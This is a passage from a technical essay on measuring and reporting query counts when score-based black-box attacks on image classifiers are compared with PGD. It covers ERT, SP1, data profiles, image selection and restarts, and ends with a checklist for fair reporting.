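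The ERT also depends on when a failing run stops, as *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) points out, and it has no value if every run fails. The stopping rule can change the ERT greatly. On Inception v3 under l2, SimBA's ERT is about 6,200 queries and Square Attack's is 1,900. With SimBA's usual step size, the perturbation would reach the bound after roughly 900 queries, so stopping it at about 1,000 would lose few successes. Its ERT would then be about 1,200, below Square Attack's, and its average over all images would fall from 4,000 to about 800, although it would still fail on more than a third of the images.

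The same paper describes a simpler measure called SP1, which is the mean query count of successful runs divided by the success rate. *BlackboxBench* uses the same calculation to measure how hard a network is to attack. For Moon's test, SP1 is about 2,600 queries for Parsimonious and 4,900 for Bandits. SP1 assumes that failed runs use as many queries on average as successful ones, which does not fit this test, where a failed Parsimonious run used up to 20,000 queries and a successful one used 1,261 on average.

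Moré and Wild (2008), in *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, proposed data profiles, which avoid guessing at the cost of failures. A data profile is a success curve with a different horizontal scale:

d(α) = the share of problems solved within α · (n + 1) evaluations

With n variables, n + 1 evaluations are enough for one rough estimate of the full gradient. The curve ends at the budget, so it requires no assumption about what would have happened later.

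This scale also gives one way to compare query budgets with PGD steps. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 20,000 queries equals 6.5 gradient estimates, about a third of the 20 gradients that PGD used in Moon's test. On Inception v3, a budget of 10,000 queries is less than 4% of one estimate, and PGD again used 20 gradients. By this measure, Parsimonious came within 1.4 percentage points of PGD on ImageNet with about one five-hundredth of the gradient information. But the scale assumes that the number of queries needed grows with the number of pixel values, and good score-based attacks avoid much of that growth by changing pixels in blocks.

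### Which images and queries count

Two papers can use the same formula for average queries but differ on whether to include images that the network misclassifies before any attack. Of the 1,000 ImageNet images that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly sampled, the network classified 792 correctly. Suppose an attack fools the network on all 792 with an average of 500 queries. If a paper also counted the other 208 images as successes after one query each, it would report an average of about 396.

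Moon et al. and Andriushchenko et al. both excluded images that the target network misclassified before the attack. Ma et al. chose images that an Inception v3 network had classified correctly and then attacked other networks, which may have already misclassified some of them. When Andriushchenko et al. corrected how the published Bandits code chose images, the mean number of queries for successful l2 attacks on Inception v3 fell from 1,858 to 1,486, although the attack had not changed.

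Early stopping favours attacks that test a complete adversarial candidate with every query. Square Attack can stop after any query, but attacks that estimate gradients often check for success only after a full step. In Ma's tests, most of the median counts for RGF, a gradient-estimation attack similar to NES, are multiples of 51, which would fit a step made of 50 probes and one further query. If so, RGF could not record a success before its 51st query, even on an easy image.

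Restarts multiply the number of queries an attack can use. Square Attack's 50 runs per image on robust MNIST networks had a combined budget of a million queries. An average that counted only the successful run would leave out most of the queries used.

Chance affects the success mean more on robust networks because it is averaged over fewer images. Over ten random seeds on Mądry's MNIST network, Square Attack's l-infinity success mean was 299 queries with a standard deviation of 47, while the standard deviation of the robust accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points. Each average covered at most about 130 of the 1,000 images, so a few slow successes could change it noticeably. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider query efficiency less important on such networks than how many images an attack can fool at all.

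Averages from different papers are also hard to compare. *Back in Black* (2021) compares an average of 73 queries for Square Attack with 27 for TREMBA. Both attacks succeeded on at least 99% of images, so failures hardly affect the averages. But Square Attack was tested on a ResNet-50 and TREMBA on a ResNet-34, and TREMBA's query count excludes the training of its generator on surrogate networks.

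### PGD in a column of query counts

Moon and colleagues' tables list PGD's step limit as its "average queries", so the figure is 20 whether PGD succeeded on 47.2% of images or on 99.9%. For the other attacks, the column gives the average number of queries over successful attacks only, so it compares PGD's limit with the other attacks' averages.

PGD's step budget should be compared with the score-based attack's query budget. On CIFAR-10, these are 20 steps and 20,000 queries. The figure of 1,261 queries is a mean over successful attacks. To compute the same kind of mean for PGD, a researcher would have to record the step at which it first fooled the network on each image and average those numbers.

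PGD's budget needs to include restarts too. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly clearly accounted for them by multiplying steps by restarts. SignHunter had 5,000 queries on both datasets, but PGD had 5,000 backward passes on MNIST and only 200 on CIFAR-10 (20 steps times 10 restarts). This makes it hard to compare how far SignHunter trails PGD on the two datasets.

*AttackBench* limits the combined number of forward and backward passes, because unequal numbers can bias comparisons even between white-box attacks. The same limit would give score-based and white-box attacks equal computing time but not equal information.

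### What recent papers report

Reporting became more uniform in 2025 and 2026, but the bias remains. BlackboxBench gives the average query count, the median and the success rate for every score-based attack, so readers never see a low average without its success rate. It is meant to identify attacks that do well on all three. Its stability check averages query counts over all 1,000 images in a set, so failed runs need a count too. *Dashed Line Defense*, from February 2026, starts from correctly classified images and counts an attack as failed when it uses up its query budget.

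Papers still commonly average query counts over successful attacks only, which can mislead. In the July 2026 paper on random logit scaling, this average is 26 times as high for the modified Square Attack that got past the AAA defence's false peaks as for the ordinary attack. But the ordinary attack failed far more often. If both attacks had a budget of 10,000 queries and each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the ordinary attack averages about 5,500 queries and the modified one about 4,300.

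The 2026 comparison of RIBA and Square Attack also reported average queries on the hardest 5% of images. This average reveals differences that a median does not show.

### The figures a fair comparison needs

A comparison between a score-based attack and PGD should report at least the following:

- the number of test images, using the same images for both attacks and only ones that the network initially classifies correctly
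- the norm and perturbation bound, and PGD's loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts
- the query budget per image, including every probe, success check and restart, and the rule for stopping early
- both success rates, with the number of images that only PGD fooled and the number that only the score-based attack fooled
- the success curve up to the full budget, with PGD's success rate as a horizontal line, or success rates at several budgets such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries
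- the success mean and median, clearly labelled, and the charged mean

Moon and colleagues' 2019 paper already reported most of this, including success curves with a dashed line for PGD. It mainly leaves out the number of images on which only one of the two attacks succeeded, which would help show whether Parsimonious's eight-image lead on CIFAR-10 was due to more than chance.
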